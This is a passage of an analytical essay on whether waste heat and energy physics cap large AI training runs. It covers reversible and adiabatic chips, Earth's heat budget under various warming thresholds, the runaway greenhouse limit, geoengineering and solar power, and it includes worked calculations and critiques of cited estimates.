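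Adiabatic circuits also give a practical reason to compute reversibly. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, explains that charge can return to the supply only if the circuit uncomputes the bit that the charge represents. If the circuit erases the bit instead, it loses the full CV², about a million times the Landauer limit in present chips. Reversibility therefore starts to save energy long before chips approach that limit.

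### More chips, each running slower

If a training run must finish in a year, a developer who runs the chips more slowly has to use more of them. In an adiabatic chip, the energy per operation is proportional to speed, so power is proportional to speed squared. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a chip at half the clock speed uses a quarter of the power, so twice as many chips can do the same work with half the total power.

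If N reversible chips together perform R operations per second, their total power is proportional to R²/N. For the same heat output, ten times the compute takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed. An ordinary computer can't make this trade, because its energy per operation does not fall when it slows down.

*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) derives the same square root from much more general physics, building on work by Michael Frank, a longtime advocate of reversible computing. Heat leaves a computer through its surface, so the speed of an ordinary computer can grow only in proportion to its surface area A. The speed of a reversible one can grow as √(AV), where V is its volume. A computer made ten times as large in every dimension could therefore run 100 times as fast if it is irreversible and about 316 times as fast if it is reversible. With no losses,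 it could run 1,000 times as fast, but Earley concludes that this is impossible at any temperature above absolute zero.

Training steps must run in order, but that still leaves a lot of room for slower chips. If a one-year run consists of a million successive updates to the model, each can take about 31 seconds, whereas a chip's clock cycle takes less than a billionth of a second. The number of chips is more likely to be the problem, both because of their price and because the factories that make them use energy and release waste heat, which also counts toward the planetary limit.

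Suppose that making a chip takes 1% of the energy that an ordinary chip uses during the run. With N times as many chips, each slowed by a factor of N, the total energy is 1/N + 0.01N times what the ordinary chips use during the run. This is lowest at N = 10, where the saving is only fivefold. If making a chip took 0.01% instead, the best choice would be a hundred times as many chips, for a fiftyfold saving. Longer-lived hardware would also help, because the manufacturing energy could be spread over more runs.

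### Leakage, clocks and errors

A slower operation gives transistors longer to leak current. Thornton writes the loss per cycle as (RC/T) × CV², plus a fixed residue from imperfect switching, plus leakage power times T. Ignoring the residue, the total is lowest when the first term, the adiabatic loss, equals the leakage loss. This minimum is proportional to the square root of the leakage power, so cutting leakage a hundredfold lowers it only tenfold and requires the circuit to run ten times slower.

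*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) modeled this tradeoff for generic logic gates, using the chip industry's roadmap for 2022 to 2037. The best adiabatic gates were about 100 times as efficient as the best conventional ones, and about 400 times as efficient at equal voltage. These gains came at a power density of around 10 milliwatts per square centimeter of chip, compared with nearly 90 watts for an H100. The results were preliminary, and the model left out one kind of leakage and all the extra circuitry that reversible designs need.

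In the model, the best adiabatic gate loses about 10^-19 joules each time it switches, which is 34 times the Landauer limit for one bit. At 300 switches per operation, the middle of the range behind the CMOS limit, this gives about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule, seven times the CMOS limit and roughly a thousandth of the Landauer figure. Uncomputing would at least double the number of switches, reducing the gain to a factor of three or four. The gain is far less than a hundredfold because the CMOS limit is already based on lower voltages and shorter wires than those in the roadmap. Some of those improvements would presumably help adiabatic chips too, so the comparison may slightly understate their advantage.

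Leakage is an engineering problem, and better devices could reduce it. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of circuits in which only leakage stops the energy loss from falling as the circuit slows. The design needs four wires for every signal and eight separately timed supply waveforms. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), converting an ordinary design to reversible logic will probably also enlarge the chip.

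A resonator usually generates the slow waveforms and takes back the returning charge. It is a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. One design from Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories reached a quality factor of about 3,000 in simulation, meaning it loses about 0.2% of its energy per cycle. Even if the logic lost no energy, a chip with that resonator could reuse its energy only about 480 times on average.

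Errors are a deeper problem in theory. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, which would need no power once the balls were moving. Bennett calculated that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to randomize the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors requires erasing information about them.

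In electronic circuits, correcting errors can require very little erasure. If one gate operation in 10^15 goes wrong, and repairing it erases a thousand bits, the average is a trillionth of a bit per operation, while an ordinary gate erases about one bit. Keeping errors that rare takes a strong signal, but an adiabatic circuit can recover most of the signal's energy. Earley finds that a designer can in principle make the energy loss per operation arbitrarily small, but the circuit then runs more slowly.

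### Running training backward

Most of the information a chip erases during training is lost inside arithmetic operations. The program also erases information when it overwrites the model's parameters at each update and discards activations (the intermediate values the network computes for each piece of text) after using them. These steps make training look like a poor candidate for reversible computing, but they account for only a small part of the erasure.

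Most of that arithmetic multiplies a parameter by an activation and adds the product to a running total. Both numbers are still in memory afterward, so a reversible circuit could undo the multiplication as soon as it had added the product. Subtraction can undo the addition if the circuit keeps the total exactly. Rounding discards digits, so the totals would need more bits than they have on current chips. After computing how each parameter should change, the machine could run the whole calculation in reverse to clear the activations, which would roughly double the number of operations.

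The remaining step is the update itself, which would erase perhaps 100 bits per parameter by overwriting the old value, the correction and the running averages that training programs keep. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so with four million tokens per update, each parameter accounts for 24 million operations between updates. At ten erasures per operation, those operations erase 240 million bits. The rest of the run could in theory be reversible, which would cut total erasure by a factor of about two million even if every update erased all its old values.

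Developers might not have to rewrite their software. Vaire intends to build the reversibility into the chip and keep its inputs and outputs conventional, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. Thornton considers repetitive arithmetic the best use for adiabatic circuits and would leave control to ordinary logic.

### What the hardware has achieved

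The largest measured saving comes from a specialized chip that is nearly twenty years old. *480-GMACS/mW Resonant Adiabatic Mixed-Signal Processor Array for Charge-Based Pattern Recognition* (Karakiewicz, Genov and Cauwenberghs, 2007) describes an array of 256 by 512 cells that multiplies vectors by matrices, the main operation in AI. Tested on face detection, it was 25 times as energy-efficient as the same array with conventional drivers. Earlier adiabatic arithmetic units had improved energy efficiency up to sevenfold. However, each cell handled only one-bit numbers and added them up as analog charge, which limits accuracy. The resonator also relied on an off-chip inductor, whose resistance set a minimum energy loss.

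Digital reversible chips have saved much less. Frank worked on prototypes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, but interest faded because they did not save energy in real use. He and Earley now work at Vaire, so two of the leading theorists in the field have a commercial interest in its success. The company's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

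Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures savings by a recovery factor, the energy used in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. Quantum Zeitgeist gives Ice River's factor as 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, or savings of 29% and 44%. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Before the August test, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire expected to halve the electricity used by many computations.

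A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of progress in AI chips at the current rate of 40% a year. Ice River is also far from competing with those chips. Vaire made it with an older 22-nanometer process and ran it at 500 megahertz. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more effort into the resonator. Vaire is targeting 1 gigahertz for later chips. Doubling the speed of the same circuit would double its adiabatic loss, so the resonator and logic must improve just to keep the present saving. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described the technology as a promising component that needs further demonstrators.

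Superconducting circuits avoid most electrical resistance, but they need refrigeration. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. If that minimum is the one for the bit's own temperature, the total energy per flip, including cooling, would be five times the room-temperature Landauer limit with a perfect refrigerator and higher with a real one.

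### What is left of the first premise

The first premise, taken literally, is false because no known law sets a minimum energy above zero for every operation. A ceiling based on the Landauer limit holds only for computers that erase bits at the usual rate. But some kind of ceiling still follows from the weaker premise that, for a given amount of hardware, faster computing releases more heat per operation. Earth has limited material for chips, and a one-year run has to reach a certain speed. The ceiling then depends on how much hardware people can build as well as how much heat they can tolerate, which makes it higher and much harder to calculate.

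For a given heat output, compute grows only with the square root of the amount of hardware. If a reversible machine already matched the Landauer figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, getting another three orders of magnitude of compute from the same heat would take a million times as much hardware, with each part running a thousand times slower. Existing devices are far from the Landauer figure. Even the modeled adiabatic transistors fall short of it by about three orders of magnitude, and the best digital chip has saved 30% of the energy. For the next two decades, the CMOS limit is the better guide to compute per joule, with perhaps half an order of magnitude more if adiabatic chips succeed.

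## Waste heat and how much of it Earth can shed

If efficiency stays near the CMOS limit, a bigger training run needs more power. The argument for a ceiling then depends on its second and third premises: electricity turns into heat where the computing happens, and Earth can shed only a limited amount of extra heat while staying at a tolerable temperature.

### Where the electricity goes

A computer turns almost all the energy it uses into heat, unlike a pump that fills a reservoir, which stores part of its energy in the raised water. The energy a computer's chips use becomes heat within about a billionth of a second. After a training run, the only energy still stored is in the memory that holds the model. A memory cell holds roughly 10^-14 joules, so a trillion 16-bit parameters hold less than a joule, while training Grok 4 used about 10^15 joules.

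Nearly all the energy people use also ends up as heat. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, point out that people mostly do work against friction, which turns it into heat, and that the land and air are opaque to most radiation. Piping a data center's warm water to nearby homes can save fuel, but the homes then lose that heat to the outdoors.

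The second premise leaves out the heat from power stations. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) cites estimates that energy conversion typically loses at least half of the input energy. If a nuclear or gas plant loses half, every watt of computing comes with another watt of heat at the plant, and Earth has to shed both. Wind turbines and dams add almost no heat, because the energy they capture would have become heat anyway. Solar panels add heat only where they absorb more sunlight than the ground beneath them would.

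### How a planet cools

Earth can lose heat only by radiating it, because conduction and convection need matter to carry heat and space is nearly empty. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8, so a 1% rise in T increases the radiated heat by about 4%.

Balbi and Lingam, physicists who study how long planets with growing technology could stay habitable, use this law to calculate how much a planet's waste heat would warm it. Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. Earth intercepts it over a disc with a quarter of the globe's surface area, so the average over the whole surface is 340 watts per square meter. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect roughly 30% of that, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square meter.

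The surface has an average temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C, and radiates 390 watts per square meter. It can radiate more than it gets from the Sun because the atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of this radiation and sends half of what it absorbs back down. If Q is the waste heat per square meter, the surface's gains equal its losses when

**238 + Q + ½εσT⁴ = σT⁴**

Collecting the temperature terms gives

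**238 + Q = τσT⁴, where τ = 1 − ε/2**

The left side is absorbed sunlight plus waste heat, and the right side is the radiation that reaches space. Today τ is 238/390, or 0.61. If it stays the same, it cancels out when we compare the temperature with T₀, the temperature without waste heat:

**T = T₀ × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)**

One watt per square meter over the whole Earth comes to 510 terawatts.

Balbi and Lingam compared this formula with Flanner's climate simulations. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square meter, a projection for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. This agreement supports the formula less than it appears to, because two errors may partly cancel. The formula describes a whole planet, so it overestimates warming in a region that loses heat through winds. It also underestimates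 warming because it leaves out the feedbacks that increase it.

### Waste heat and greenhouse warming

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts. Spread over the globe, the resulting waste heat is 0.04 watts per square meter. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), estimates that human activity since 1750 has added a net 2.72 watts per square meter of heating, after subtracting the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles in the air). Greenhouse gases alone account for 3.84. Waste heat is about 70 times smaller than the net figure and about 95 times smaller than the greenhouse gas figure. Skeptical Science, a climate education website, gives a range of 60 to 100.

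Waste heat adds to the energy coming in, while greenhouse gases lower τ and so make it harder for energy to escape. Burning a ton of coal releases its heat once, but the carbon dioxide goes on trapping heat for centuries. If every data center shut down tomorrow, their waste heat would stop almost immediately. But switching them to carbon-free power would not remove the heat, because a data center powered by fusion would heat its surroundings as much as one powered by gas.

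Waste heat entered climate science as a side point in research on ice ages. In *Effect of Solar Radiation Variations*, Budyko (1969) calculated that a drop of about 1.6% in sunlight could let ice spread to the equator. He suggested that growing energy use would prevent this, because at the growth rate of the time, the heat it released would become comparable to the Sun's in less than two hundred years. Reaching that level from the roughly 7 terawatts used in 1969 would require energy use to grow about 5% a year, compared with an industrial-era average of about 2%.

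In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner treated waste heat as a general limit on the growth of technological civilizations. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to the problem during a climate seminar in 2007, according to Common Dreams (2009). Balbi and Lingam summarize his estimate as about 10 degrees of warming in 350 years. The formula gives a similar result. If power use grew 2% a year from about 17 terawatts in 2008, it would reach 17,000 terawatts after 350 years and warm Earth by just under 10 degrees.

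*limits to clean energy* (2008), a blog post about an article by Chaisson, estimates that waste heat would reach about a third of a watt per square meter if everyone used as much energy as Americans do. That looks high, since eight billion people using ten kilowatts each would need 80 terawatts, or 0.16 watts per square meter. Waste heat becomes a global problem only if energy use keeps growing long after everyone has reached that level.

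Flanner simulated the regional effects of waste heat. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research's page *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives his estimates for 2005 as 0.028 watts per square meter globally, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In such regions, waste heat was up to 40% as strong as the local heating from carbon dioxide. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* reports that waste heat at current levels or those projected for 2040 had no clear effect at continental scale, but a scenario for 2100 produced 0.4 to 0.9 degrees of warming across continents.

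### The heat budget for one degree

If the atmosphere and Earth's reflectivity stayed the same, as the formula assumes, each 3.3 watts per square meter would cause one degree of warming near today's temperature (4 × 238/288), and the heat budget for one degree would be about 1,700 terawatts. The real budget is smaller because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Clouds probably amplify warming too, though Forster and colleagues consider them the largest source of uncertainty.

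With all known feedbacks included, Forster and colleagues estimate that Earth sheds an extra 1.16 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81. The warmer surface would send an extra 3.3 watts per square meter to space if nothing else changed, but the feedbacks reduce that by about 2.1.

If Earth sheds an extra 1.16 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, it takes about 590 terawatts of waste heat to warm it by one degree. That is roughly 30 times present energy use. Uncertainty in the feedbacks gives a range of 260 to 920 terawatts. Another estimate in the same chapter gives a similar figure. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts per square meter and eventually warms Earth by about 3 degrees, which works out to 1.31 watts per square meter per degree, or 670 terawatts for one degree. Both estimates assume that heat released at the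 surface has the same effect as heat trapped by greenhouse gases.

The budget applies to sustained heating, because the oceans warm slowly. A year at 600 terawatts would release 1.9 × 10^22 joules, about as much heat as Earth gained every eighteen months between 2006 and 2018. If all of it stayed in the top 70 meters of the ocean, it would warm that water by less than 0.2 degrees. A one-year run could therefore exceed the budget several times over without warming the planet by a full degree. But a company that had built 600 terawatts of data centers would be unlikely to switch them off after a year, so the long-term budget is the sensible one to use.

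The warming also depends on where the heat is released. If the data centers stood on 1% of Earth's surface, an area somewhat larger than the European Union, 600 terawatts would heat that area by nearly 120 watts per square meter, about half the average sunlight Earth absorbs per square meter. Winds would carry much of this heat away, but the region would still warm by far more than one degree.

### How hot is too hot

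One degree of warming is only an example. Human activity had already warmed Earth by about 1.3 degrees by 2019, so another degree from waste heat would bring the total to about 2.3, even with no further greenhouse warming. Accepting more warming would allow a larger heat budget, and published thresholds vary widely.

Balbi and Lingam use two temperature thresholds. The lower one, 6 degrees of warming, comes from a 2018 modeling study by Strona and Bradshaw, who concluded that warming this much, this rapidly, might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity, because species depend on one another. Earlier work had used 12 degrees, at which heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. The higher threshold is an average surface temperature of about 330 kelvin (57°C), roughly where some models predict a moist greenhouse. In a moist greenhouse, water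 vapor reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it. The hydrogen then escapes to space, and the planet slowly loses its oceans. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit higher still, at the boiling point of water.

| Warming | Threshold | Waste heat without feedbacks (terawatts) | Waste heat with today's feedbacks (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | Example budget | 1,700 | 600 |
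| 6 degrees | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 12 degrees | Severe heat stress over large areas | 22,000 | 7,100 |
| 42 degrees | Moist greenhouse, 330 kelvin | 88,000 | Not applicable |
| 85 degrees | Boiling point, 373 kelvin | 220,000 | Not applicable |

The last column multiplies the warming in degrees by 1.16 watts per square meter. It probably overstates the budgets for 6 and 12 degrees, because Forster and colleagues expect the feedbacks to strengthen as Earth warms. The method fails for the two highest thresholds, where the figures without feedbacks are also far too high.

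### The limit of a wet atmosphere

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why there is a limit to how much heat Earth can shed by warming up. In a very warm and humid atmosphere, water vapor absorbs nearly all the heat radiation from below. The radiation that escapes comes from a layer high in the atmosphere whose temperature stays the same however hot the surface gets, so further warming doesn't increase it. Published estimates put the limit between about 285 and 310 watts per square meter. Earth now emits 239, which leaves room for another 45 to 70 watts per square meter, or about 23,000 to 36,000 terawatts over the whole planet.

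A planet that takes in more than the maximum keeps heating up until its surface reaches about 1,400 kelvin. The heating stops there because the surface glows at shorter wavelengths, which water vapor absorbs less, but by then the oceans have evaporated. This process, called the runaway greenhouse, would begin long before waste heat reached the 88,000 or 220,000 terawatts in the table.

The boiling point of water at today's atmospheric pressure, 373 kelvin, is a poor threshold. At that temperature, evaporated water would have doubled the pressure of the atmosphere, which would raise the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson note that a liquid ocean would survive up to 647 kelvin. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) wrongly claims that Earth is already shedding heat at close to its maximum rate. Even by the lowest estimate, Earth could shed over a thousand times today's waste heat,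 although producing that much would make the planet disastrously hot.

Humidity varies from place to place in real atmospheres. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) raised the sunlight step by step in a three-dimensional climate model. The runaway began when sunlight averaged about 375 watts per square meter, compared with 341 today. The subtropics, where dry air sinks, let more heat out than a fully humid atmosphere could. Clouds made the runaway come sooner, although earlier researchers had expected them to delay it.

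Because a planet reflects some sunlight but none of its waste heat, it takes less waste heat than extra sunlight to cause the same warming. If Earth reflected 20% to 30% of the extra 34 watts of sunlight per square meter in Leconte and colleagues' model, the same warming would take 24 to 27 watts of waste heat per square meter, or about 12,000 to 14,000 terawatts over the whole planet.

Other models differ widely. *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars* (Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues, 2013) used a one-dimensional model without clouds, in which the runaway began with 6% more sunlight than today. In *Inner Edge of Habitable Zones for Earth-sized Planets* (2019), a planet with plenty of surface water could take about 30% more. The same conversion gives a range of about 7,000 to 42,000 terawatts. Even the higher figure is less than half the 88,000 terawatts that the simple formula allows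 for a moist greenhouse.

The moist greenhouse is in doubt. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) reports that its estimated threshold fell between 1993 and 2013 from 10% more sunlight than today to about 1.4% more. But Leconte and colleagues found that the upper atmosphere stayed too cold and dry for much water to escape, even just before the runaway. Balbi and Lingam still list that study among those supporting the 330-kelvin (57°C) threshold. Even a planet that does start losing water this way can keep its oceans for a very long time. An average surface temperature of 57°C would be deadly long before the water was gone, so the relevant thresholds for planning data centers are the first few degrees of warming.

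### A faulty estimate of the maximum

Balbi and Lingam also express the limit on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power P they use. The rating is K = log₁₀(P/10^6 watts)/10, so each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1. Humanity is at about 0.73, and K = 1 corresponds to 10,000 terawatts. They report that an Earth-like planet would lose habitable conditions when its civilization reached a K of about 0.85 to 0.9.

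That cannot be right, because it corresponds to only 320 to 1,000 terawatts, and even 1,000 terawatts would warm Earth by just 0.6 degrees under their own warming formula.

The error seems to be a missing unit conversion. The calculation multiplies the planet's surface area by the difference between the strongest and weakest starlight under which it could be habitable to get the maximum power. The limits come from Kopparapu and colleagues, who express starlight as a multiple of what Earth receives. For a star like the Sun, the cautious limits are 1.015 and 0.343, and the optimistic ones are 1.76 and 0.32. Multiplying the differences by 1,360 watts per square meter gives 914 and 1,958 watts per square meter, and K values of 1.17 and 1.20. Without that step, K is 0.85 and 0.89, almost exactly the published range.

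Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate is not useful for Earth. A K of 1.17 is about 470,000 terawatts, more than twice the sunlight that strikes the planet. The calculation starts with a planet at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, which has far more room to warm than Earth does. It also adds waste heat averaged over the whole globe to starlight measured on a surface facing the star. This mismatch makes the allowance for waste heat at least four times too large. Earth's energy balance and a chosen amount of warming are a better basis for a ceiling.

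### Cooling the planet by engineering

The third premise assumes that people would change Earth's energy balance only by adding waste heat. They could also try to reflect more sunlight or help more heat escape. Reducing the sunlight that Earth absorbs by only about 0.5% would offset 600 terawatts of waste heat.

One proposal is to put a cloud of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun. Goldblatt and Watson discuss a design that would block 1.8% of sunlight, or about 6 watts per square meter. Earth would have reflected some of that anyway, so absorbed sunlight would fall by about 4.3 watts per square meter. This would offset 2,200 terawatts of waste heat, nearly four times the one-degree budget. Each shade might last only a few decades, so they would need constant replacement.

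Adding reflective particles to the stratosphere would be simpler. Budyko proposed cooling Earth with sulfate particles in 1974, according to Skeptical Science. Forster and colleagues estimate that aerosols from human activity already cool the planet by about 1.1 watts per square meter. Roughly doubling that cooling would offset 600 terawatts of waste heat.

Goldblatt and Watson consider such particles too short-lived to protect Earth from a permanent threat, such as the slow brightening of the Sun. The objection is weaker for data centers, because operators could shut down the computers and stop the extra heat if the particles ran out or the sunshades failed. That assumes they would be willing, which is less certain if much of the economy depended on the computers. Dimming sunlight everywhere would also leave the areas around the data centers too hot and other places too cool.

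Removing greenhouse gases would let Earth shed more heat at the same temperature. The carbon dioxide that people have added since 1750 accounts for 2.16 watts per square meter of radiative forcing. Removing all of it would let Earth shed about 1,100 terawatts of waste heat without warming, and would not require maintaining a sunshade.

Radiating panels might also send heat straight through the atmosphere to space. Water vapor absorbs only weakly between 8 and 12 micrometers, and much of Earth's heat escapes through this window. Ordinary ground already radiates well at these wavelengths, so covering it with a better emitter would gain little, apart from any sunlight the material reflected. Hotter surfaces would emit more. An ideal panel at 350 kelvin (77°C) emits about 245 watts per square meter in this band, compared with 98 from an ideal surface at 288 kelvin.

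If such panels emitted only at these wavelengths and lost no heat to the air, shedding 600 terawatts would take about 4 million square kilometers of them under permanently clear skies, nearly the area of the European Union. Clouds, humidity and heat lost to the air would considerably increase the area needed. An economy able to build 600 terawatts of data centers might still manage it, so this objection to the third premise has some force. The panels would work best while the planet was still cool, because warming adds water vapor, which absorbs some of the radiation at these wavelengths.

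Engineering could thus raise the heat budget, perhaps by a factor of ten, if people accepted a large and permanent intervention in the climate. Shading could not raise it indefinitely. Reducing absorbed sunlight by a tenth would allow 12,000 terawatts of waste heat, but it would harm crops and reduce solar power. Blocking all sunlight would allow 121,000 terawatts at today's temperature, about 200 times the one-degree budget, but no plants could grow outdoors.

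## Sunlight as a supply of power and a source of heat

Sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy on Earth, and the amount people can capture limits how much solar power computers could use. Solar power is only partly exempt from the heat limit, even though the sunlight would arrive anyway.

### From sunlight to electricity

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that strike Earth the "Solar Ceiling." Reaching it would require collectors that capture all of that sunlight without loss. Clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half of the sunlight before it reaches the surface. Averaged over day and night, all seasons and the whole globe, the surface receives about 185 watts per square meter, or 94,000 terawatts in total. The amount varies widely by location. Figures from Stern, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform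 afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies*, work out to 242 watts per square meter at a desert site in southern Israel, 171 in Panama and 103 in Germany.

Solar cells waste most of the sunlight that hits them. Light comes in photons, packets of energy whose size depends on the color, and a photon can free an electron in the cell only if it carries more than a threshold energy called the band gap. Infrared photons below the threshold produce no electricity. A blue photon carries more energy than the band gap, but the electron quickly loses the excess as heat. A material with a smaller band gap uses more of the photons but gets less energy from each. At the best compromise, a cell with a single light-absorbing material can convert about 33% of the energy in sunlight to electricity, a maximum known as the Shockley–Queisser limit. Commercial panels convert just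 over 20%. Cells that stack several materials have exceeded 33% in the laboratory, but even an infinite stack could convert only about two-thirds of ordinary sunlight.

| Sunlight or electricity | Average power (terawatts) |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that strikes Earth | 174,000 |
| Sunlight that reaches land and sea | 94,000 |
| Panels at the 33% limit over the whole surface | 31,000 |
| Panels at 20% over the whole surface | 19,000 |
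| Panels at 20% over all land | 5,500 |
| Panels at 20% over a tenth of all land | 550 |

Even the last row is calculated for panels packed edge to edge, but real solar fields leave gaps so that the panels don't shade one another. At the Israeli field that Stern and colleagues studied, panels cover 43% of the ground. Each square meter of land there receives 2,122 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year and produces 123 kilowatt-hours of electricity, an overall efficiency of 5.8%. The panels are old, with a rated efficiency of about 15%. Panels rated at 20% in the same layout would raise the field's overall efficiency to about 8%. At that efficiency, a tenth of all land would yield 220 terawatts instead of 550.

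### Land, crops and other renewables

Drylands are the obvious place to build solar fields because they have few clouds and little farming, and they have plenty of land for present needs. Stern and colleagues calculate that fields like the Israeli one could meet the world's expected electricity demand in 2050, an average of 6.3 terawatts, from 440,000 square kilometers, or 0.75% of the world's drylands. Supplying 550 terawatts would take about half of the drylands, even with the better panels. Stern and colleagues also note that if every country met its own energy demand with domestic solar power, some would need more land than their cities and cropland cover combined.

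Plants can live alongside solar farms only because the panels let some light through. *A mosaic of microclimates*, a review of wildlife habitat at large solar facilities, cites a Chinese desert where panels cut the light available for photosynthesis by 87%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms on albedo, vegetation*, compared satellite images of 116 solar farms with the land around them. Greenness fell by 8% on average and by 19% on North American cropland. But Science Feedback's *Can solar panels warm their surroundings?* cites a survey of more than 50,000 solar farms in which vegetation increased at 52%, and reports that shade can raise the yield of crops such as potatoes and peppers. Those solar farms have gaps between their rows, whereas panels packed edge to edge over a tenth of all land would leave the plants beneath them almost no light.

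Wind and hydropower draw on the same sunlight. Uneven heating drives the winds, but only about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, roughly 1,000 terawatts, becomes the kinetic energy of moving air. Much of that energy is too high up for turbines to reach, and each row of turbines slows the wind for the rows behind it. Estimates of how much power turbines could extract range from tens of terawatts to several hundred. Hydropower has much less potential. Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometers of water to the sea each year from land with an average height of about 800 meters. Dams that captured the entire drop would produce about 10 terawatts.

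*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* traces all renewable energy back to the Sun, which leaves out tides and geothermal heat. Neither would add much to the total. According to Balbi and Lingam, radioactive decay inside Earth releases only 0.074 watts per square meter, or 38 terawatts across Earth's surface.

### Why solar power adds heat

Solar panels usually add some heat to Earth because they are darker than the ground they cover and absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected back to space. This lowers Earth's albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects. The idea that solar power adds no heat holds only for sunlight that would have warmed the ground without the panels. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* makes a similar distinction, describing the heat from fusion and fossil fuels as "new" because that heat was not already part of the flow from the Sun.

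Balbi and Lingam calculate the effect for a planet with albedo A, on which panels with albedo A_s cover a fraction f of the surface. Average sunlight is S/4, or 340 watts per square meter. The panels absorb an extra (S/4) × f × (A − A_s) and supply (S/4) × f × (1 − A_s) of useful power. Dividing the first by the second gives

**extra heat per watt of useful power = (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)**

With Earth's albedo of 0.3, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of extra heat for every useful watt. Black panels that caught all the sunlight striking Earth would supply 174,000 terawatts and add 102 watts per square meter of heat. The planet would then have to shed 340 watts per square meter, but only 285 to 310 can escape through a very humid atmosphere, so the extra heat would set off a runaway greenhouse. The warming would far exceed the 27 degrees that Balbi and Lingam's temperature formula gives for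 this case.

Balbi and Lingam's formula makes solar power look better than it is, because it assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb into useful power. They acknowledge that this makes their figure a lower bound. They also use the albedo of the whole planet, which comes largely from clouds, whereas panels change only the albedo of the ground.

Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, start from the ground instead. The extra heat is the drop in the ground's albedo times the sunlight that falls on the panels. Dividing this by the electricity the panels produce gives

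**extra heat per watt of electricity = (ground albedo − panel albedo)/efficiency**

The electricity also ends up as heat, but the formula already includes it because that energy was part of the sunlight the panels absorbed. Cowern and Ahn assume an average ground albedo of 0.3, nearly black panels and efficiencies between 17% and 50%. Each watt of electricity then adds 1.8 watts of heat at the lowest efficiency and 0.6 watts at the highest.

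### Desert, ocean and nuclear plant

Suppose a square meter of bright desert receives 250 watts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it. The sand absorbs 175 watts. A solar panel in its place reflects 10% and absorbs 225 watts. If the panel is 20% efficient, it sends 50 watts to a data center and turns the other 175 into heat on the spot, as much as the sand did. The desert gets no extra heat, but the data center releases 50 watts of heat from sunlight that the sand would have reflected. Each watt of electricity therefore adds one watt of heat to the planet.

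Panels add less heat when they cover darker surfaces. The open ocean reflects only about 6% of sunlight, less than the panel does, so floating panels would slightly cool the planet, by 0.2 watts per watt of electricity. Forests reflect 12% to 14%, according to Stern and colleagues, so panels in their place would add only 0.1 to 0.2 watts. In practice, clearing a forest would release its carbon, and panels are difficult to maintain on the open ocean.

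All the heat from a nuclear plant adds to what the Earth already absorbs from sunlight. Cowern and Ahn assume that nuclear and fossil plants convert 35% to 50% of their heat into electricity. At 35%, each watt of electricity requires 2.9 watts of heat, of which 1.9 are released at the plant and 1 at the data center. A fusion plant driving an ordinary steam turbine would need about the same amount of heat. For a given heat budget, desert solar power could therefore run about three times as much computing as fission or fusion.

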